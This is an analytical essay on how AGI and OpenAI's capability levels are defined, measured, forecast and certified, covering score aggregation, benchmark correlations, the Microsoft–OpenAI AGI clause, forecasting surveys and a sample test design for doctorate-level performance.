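The AGI score contains the same rule, except that it doesn't cover physical abilities. A system can't earn more than 10 points in any domain, so it can only reach 100% with full marks in all ten, and every value of p then also gives 100%. Fourati's objection therefore applies only to the use of lower scores to describe progress towards AGI, not to the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. The objection would matter a great deal if someone set a numbered level at, say, 80%, because a system could then reach it while scoring zero in two domains.

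If a level requires a pass in every domain, a system can miss it because of one inaccurate test as well as one weak ability. Suppose a system is good enough in every domain but has a 5% chance of failing each test by accident, independently of the others. With ten domains, its chance of passing every test is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With fifty academic fields, it is about 8%. Allowing retests would reduce accidental failures, but it would also give weak systems more chances to pass.

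Under this rule, Level 2 of OpenAI's five levels would require doctorate-level ability in every field that awards doctorates, which is beyond any individual person.

### Uneven people and uneven jobs

People also have gaps. A deaf historian would get few or no points for auditory processing, so her overall score would be at or near zero if it were calculated as a minimum or geometric mean. Hardly anyone would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a score of 100% as that of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, so most educated adults would presumably fall short of it. Experts also fall short outside their field, as shown by the GPQA scores of scientists answering questions in other sciences.

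Fourati partly replies by citing research that links extreme imbalance between a person's abilities to impairment in daily life. That link holds for severe amnesia but not in the same sense for deafness, since a deaf person can think as well as anyone. So a formula that treats all ten domains alike can't be right about which gaps are disqualifying. Someone has to make the case for each domain separately, and the case is stronger for memory than for music.

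Humans and machines still have different gaps in their abilities. Most people lack advanced skills that take years to learn, such as organic chemistry, but nearly all can remember what a colleague told them last week. GPT-5 had the advanced skills but lacked this ordinary one, so we can't assume it has the other abilities we would expect of a person with a doctorate.

Whether a gap matters also depends on the work. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, compares AI's profile across the nine domains with what each occupation requires. The smaller the gap, the more exposed the occupation. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of work that involves routine information and is furthest from meeting those of work that relies on judgment, responsibility and understanding other people. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and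 administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The OECD says the measure shows potential exposure and does not forecast job losses.

A simple index of this kind could be

gap = Σ max(0, r_i − a_i)

where r_i is the level the job requires in domain i and a_i is the level AI has reached. In this version, which is only an illustration, a strength in one domain can't pay for a shortfall in another, and a shortfall doesn't count if the job doesn't need the ability. With the ratings of November 2024, a job that needs Level 3 in language and in problem solving and Level 1 in manipulation would have a gap of 1. AI's inability to handle crowded shelves would make no difference to it.

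A total can still mislead. Food preparation is among the occupations closest to AI, even though the OECD rates robots' handling of objects at Level 2, which covers only controlled and fairly tidy settings. These jobs probably demand little in most of the nine domains, so their total gap is small, but the gap in handling objects keeps robots out of a busy kitchen. For a decision about a particular job, the largest gap in any one domain may be more useful than the total.

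### Do the abilities rise together?

The choice of rule would hardly matter if systems that were good in one domain were always equally good in the others. People's abilities do tend to be correlated, and Krakauer reports that a single general factor usually explains 40 to 60% of the variation in their scores. The rest comes from more specific abilities and measurement error, so a person's abilities can still differ widely between domains.

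Language models show a stronger version of this pattern. Krakauer calculated the correlations between eight benchmarks, ranging from common sense to coding. All 28 were positive, with an average of 0.82. He then looked for a general factor in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, using a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the models. The share of the variation that this sum explains is

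share = λ₁ ÷ K

where K is the number of benchmarks and λ₁, the first eigenvalue of the correlation table, can't be larger than K. Here λ₁ was 4.5 and K was 5, so the general factor explained 90%. A much larger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), which covered 591 models and 12 tests, found about 66%. They described the common factor as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled learned knowledge and they found little sign of flexible reasoning.

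Part of the 90% only reflects the passage of time, because newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%. That is still high, but a straight line may not capture all the progress over time, and models released in the same month also differ in size.

Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialization hidden beneath the general factor, but most of it is probably arithmetic. After subtracting a model's overall level, a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests of about equal weight, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4. More interestingly, competition mathematics still correlated positively with GPQA (0.59), and simple word problems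 with coding (0.53). That suggests two groups of abilities, though with only 19 models it is a hint at best.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that correlations across 591 models don't establish that models' abilities divide up the way human ones do in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or that later systems will follow the same pattern. It also cites a case in which psychological tests designed for people ranked language models differently from the models' actual behaviour on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those are attitudes, not abilities, but the case is a good reason to check that a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine.

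Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on abilities rising together, since it gives each model one number.

| Model | Release | Index | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The number can distinguish a 2026 model from a 2023 model, but not the last two models in the table from each other. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software show which models are better at each subject, which this number isn't meant to do.

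Strong correlations are also compatible with very uneven abilities. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 in mathematics and 6, 8 and 10 in memory. The correlation is a perfect 1, and a single factor explains everything, but each model scores ten times as high in mathematics as in memory. Correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show how a model's abilities compare with people's, which is what a jagged profile describes. An ability that every model lacks drops out of the analysis, because a correlation can't be calculated when all the scores are the same. This would happen to memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

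The clearest recent example of a gap comes from ARC-AGI-3's instruction-free games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 had just set a record on Epoch AI's index, so a model near the top in general ability scored close to zero at learning unfamiliar games. The scores exaggerate the gap somewhat because they penalize wasted moves.

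That gap didn't last, since GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% even on the Standard harness. Formal reasoning, which the OECD cited in 2025 as a weakness of language models, has improved similarly. Memory storage improved more slowly, with no gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

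## Who decides that a level is reached, and what forecasters are asked

OpenAI wrote the five levels and has so far been the only judge of whether it has reached them. When Altman said in November 2024 that he thought o1 had reached Level 2, he didn't name a test that the model had to pass.

### The automated research intern

OpenAI's next declaration of this kind was more careful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces it to October 2025, when Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had met the first deadline. It defined a research intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

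Unlike the claim about Level 2, this one came with data. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is consistent with the definition, since an intern under human direction is supposed to get help. But the definition also covers tasks of a few days, and OpenAI gave no intervention figure for anything longer than eight hours. OpenAI later estimated that its agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, but it had not set a required success rate, so whether 35% is enough is a matter of judgment.

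The published success rates may also be inaccurate, because an AI classifier was used to classify tasks as successful or not, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the included ones, the published rates are too high.

The figure that got the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organization. It counts running time, so three agents that ran for eight hours and produced nothing would still add three workdays. eWeek points out that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

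Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and the evidence comes from work sessions that outsiders can't see. But a company can give outsiders access, as Anthropic did when METR studied how AI had affected Anthropic's research.

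### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Little depended on whether o1 was a Reasoner, but for several years a good deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, because its agreements with Microsoft gave Microsoft different rights before and after that point. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive wordings of the clause.

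| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's Charter had the only public definition | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | The same rights |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusive rights, access to research methods, revenue share |
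| April 2026 | None mentioned | Nobody named | Nothing in the published terms |

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is reasonable as a goal, but two companies in a dispute over billions of dollars could argue for years about what "most" and "outperform" mean. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

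The profit test became public in December 2024, when The Information described investor documents about the 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The test makes more sense as a contract term than as a measure of intelligence, because accountants can check profits and because it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before the technology was worth that much. It is a poor measure of intelligence because a dull but popular product could pass, while a free system that outperformed every scientist would fail. The agreement also required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, not that they had already done so, so the companies could still have disagreed about the date.

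In October 2025 the companies added an outside check. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, but three other things would depend on AGI:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI;
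- its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first;
- the agreement to share revenue would end when the panel verified AGI.

The announcement didn't include a definition for the panel to apply or specify who would choose its members. It also gave the panel no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring it too early but not from waiting too long. This probably suited Microsoft, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early end to the revenue share.

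In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. This was not very informative, because the companies hadn't published the definition. Two months later they changed the terms again. In an announcement that doesn't mention AGI, OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft's license would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's revenue share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

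Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge agreed. The published terms support this, though not completely, because they don't mention the panel or cover Microsoft's access to research methods, which could also have ended with AGI under the 2025 terms. The best confirmation came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who told reporters in September 2026 that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

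Brockman ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. When a reporter asked whether he was making a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack quoted by Siegler.

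Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel. By September 2026 it would have had no known legal effect, so Brockman could say what he thought without committing OpenAI to proving it. The newsletter Tech Trenches also reported that the launch materials had no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is closer to the Charter's definition than the mathematics, puzzle and hacking tests whose scores OpenAI did publish. But its tasks are much smaller than whole jobs, as the newsletter acknowledges, so a high score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI.

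### Scoring the definitions themselves

The history of the clause suggests that both the wording of a definition and the choice of who applies it need scrutiny. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for both, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, groups existing definitions by what they count as an achievement and rates an example from each group as low, partial or high on five criteria. He doesn't offer a new definition.

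The criteria are whether competent people could agree on a test's result, whether the definition requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, and specifies the standard of comparison, and whether the same rule would give comparable results over time.

| What counts as the achievement | Example | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | A general version of the claim | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
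| Replacing paid work | OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A place on a scale of abilities | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a person's mental abilities | The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | The ARC-AGI benchmarks | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

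Aguilera Briones does not total the ratings, because a total would hide the differences he wants to show. He also adds an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI reportedly held the power to certify until 2025, then shared it with a panel, and the companies rewrote the arrangement again six months later.

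He applies the framework to the typical argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The argument can succeed if outperforming people at tasks is enough. It fails under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, who also compare systems with a well-educated adult but require the full range of abilities. The two sides may agree on the reference group and every score, yet disagree about whether the systems are AGI because they combine the scores differently.

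The Level 2 sentence would do badly on these criteria. It gives a standard of comparison but doesn't specify the field, require more than one domain or mention autonomy. OpenAI also warned from the start that the levels might change. An audit would find no independent judge, since OpenAI wrote the level, benefits from reaching it and announces that it has done so.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he concedes that this demonstrates the method without validating it. Nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings, and at least one rating looks doubtful. He rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as highly testable because it draws on a century of human testing. A second rater might reasonably have rated it "partial", because Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to arrive at somewhat different scores.

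Technical precision doesn't solve the problem of the judge either. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity. This is a score of how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of a text of N pieces, then

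perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Anyone with access to the probabilities can calculate it, and companies that used the same text and divided it up in the same way would get comparable results. But perplexity compares models with each other, and a limit relative to people also requires a human score. People don't normally attach probabilities to the next word, and a chemist with a doctorate wouldn't necessarily be good at it. Constantin points out that the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

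### What forecasters are asked

Forecasters also need a definition that lets people judge whether a level has been reached, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the forecasts were right. The three best-known sets of forecasts use quite different definitions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and also superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast.

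The AI Impacts medians below are as cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The institute's figures are from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, and the Metaculus dates are from the site's list of questions on July 26, 2026.

| Question | What AI must do | Who answered, and when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, late 2023 | 2047 |
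| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | The same for every occupation | AI researchers, late 2023 | 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | The same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four tests | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
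| "First general" AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four harder tests, including a robotic one | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |

The largest difference comes from wording alone. AI Impacts put its two questions to different, randomly chosen parts of the same sample, so neither the people nor the date can explain the 69 years between the medians. Such a gap is hard to justify logically, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Most likely, "every task" is easier to imagine in the abstract, while the question about occupations made researchers think about actual jobs because it followed questions about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and other workers.

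Forecasts have changed over time even when the wording stayed the same. When AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence in 2022, the median forecast was 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two conferences to six, which may account for some of the change but probably not much.

Among people who follow the subject, the choice of forecaster seems to matter least. The institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same survey, and their medians are only three years apart.

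It would be a mistake to compare medians from different surveys as if only one of these things had changed. The AI researchers of 2023 and the superforecasters of 2026 both arrived at 2047, which might suggest that three years of rapid progress had changed nobody's mind. But the institute leaves out physical work, which makes its standard easier to reach, and uses the 90th percentile of professionals, which makes it harder. Its dates also apply only if AGI arrives this century. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists was 80%, so the typical expert gives it a chance of roughly

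0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. (Medians don't multiply exactly, so this is approximate.) The year in which the experts think AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is therefore later than 2050. The AI Impacts medians have no such condition attached.

The institute's question is also unusual in that AGI counts as reached when most of the panel agrees that it exists. This avoids having to design a test for every occupation, but forecasters must predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

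Metaculus relies on tests instead. For weakly general AI, a single system has to pass for human in a fairly easy typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, beat three quarters of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and learn an old video game from a limited amount of play. The tests for the first general AI include a longer conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, programming problems, and building a complicated model car from instructions. The system also needs to score at least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam and 90% on average.

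These conditions are much more precise than "human-level", but they have other problems. The model car condition probably explains much of the four-year gap between the two dates, although it has little to do with what most people mean by intelligence. For the easier conversation test, Metaculus refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that last ran in 2019. The date of August 2028 may therefore partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to choose to run all four tests on one system.

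None of these questions closely matches the Level 2 sentence. In the AI Impacts survey, the "unaided" machines can apparently use a search engine, and the workers they are compared with presumably have their normal equipment. A person could believe, without contradiction, that AI reached Level 2 in 2024 and that high-level machine intelligence is fifty years away.

### The Level 2 sentence as a question with an answer

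Anyone forecasting Level 2, or declaring it in a way that others could check, would have to fill in what the sentence leaves out. The two invented questions below do this, both with a deadline of December 31, 2028. They differ only in the number of fields and the rule about tools.

| Part | Chemistry question | Ten-field question |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Chemistry | Ten, named in advance, including chemistry, mathematics, law and history |
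| Tools for people | Pen and paper | Web search, a code interpreter and the usual software of the field, but no generative AI |
| Tools for the AI | None, though it may write out its reasoning | Web search, a code interpreter and the same software |
| Reference group | 40 people per field with a doctorate in that field who still work in it | The same |
| Tasks | 40 unpublished problems per field, each with a definite answer and a limit of 15 minutes | The same |
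| Statistic | The AI's average on its first attempt, minus the people's average | The same |
| Margin | Confidence that the AI is less than 5 points behind, at the 95% level | The same |
| Combining fields | The AI must pass in every field on the list | The same |
| Judge | A scientific academy with no stake in an AI company, which sets the problems, runs both sides and publishes every score | The same |

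Taking "basic" to mean "short and with a definite answer" is a choice, though it matches Altman's description of what o1 was good at. Someone who thinks Level 2 should include an hour of expert work, as in OpenAI's September 2024 draft, would write longer tasks.

"As well as" has become a margin, because no experiment can show that two averages are exactly equal. Let D be the AI's average minus the people's average, and SE the standard error of that difference. The AI passes if

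D − 1.645 × SE > −5

If the standard deviation is 12 points, as in the earlier invented example, and the problems and the AI's score are treated as fixed, 40 chemists give a standard error of 12 ÷ √40, or about 1.9 points. The AI can then average up to 1.9 points less than the chemists and still pass. With ten chemists, the standard error would be 3.8 points, and the AI would have to beat their average by at least 1.2 points. So a company that wanted to claim the level would have a reason to pay for a larger human sample. If the AI only had to match the chemists' average, the company could succeed with a small sample that happened to score low.

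An AI is less likely to pass in all ten fields than in one. Suppose it is exactly as good as the experts in every field. It has about an 84% chance of passing in any one of them, because its measured score will sometimes fall too low by chance. Its chance of passing in all ten is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. An AI that was 3 points better than the experts in every field would have a 95% chance. Under these rules, the ten-field question therefore requires an AI that is slightly better than people with doctorates, although it is worded to require only one that is about as good. A designer could fix this with more people or a wider margin, but should do so before seeing any results.

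Most of the existing evidence on the chemistry question comes from GPQA. Astra must have answered at least 91% of the Diamond chemistry questions correctly, which strongly suggests that the answer is yes. This doesn't settle the question, because the GPQA questions are public and multiple-choice, and there is no separate score for chemists working with only pen and paper. FrontierScience has newer short-answer tasks, but no human score. Collecting the missing evidence would take only a few dozen chemists, each spending about ten hours on new problems.

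There is less evidence on the ten-field question. Claude Opus 5 scored 65% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but there is no score for specialists working in their own fields with the same tools. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but that result covers only one of the ten fields and also has no human score for comparison. GDPval covers a wide range of work, but occupations aren't academic fields, and many of the people in them have no doctorate.

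The largest unknown is how much the tools would help the people. Access to the web and a code interpreter raised Opus 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam by about 8 points. If a historian gained 20 points from access to her sources, an AI that led her by 10 points without tools and gained 8 with them would end up 2 points behind, just outside the allowed margin.
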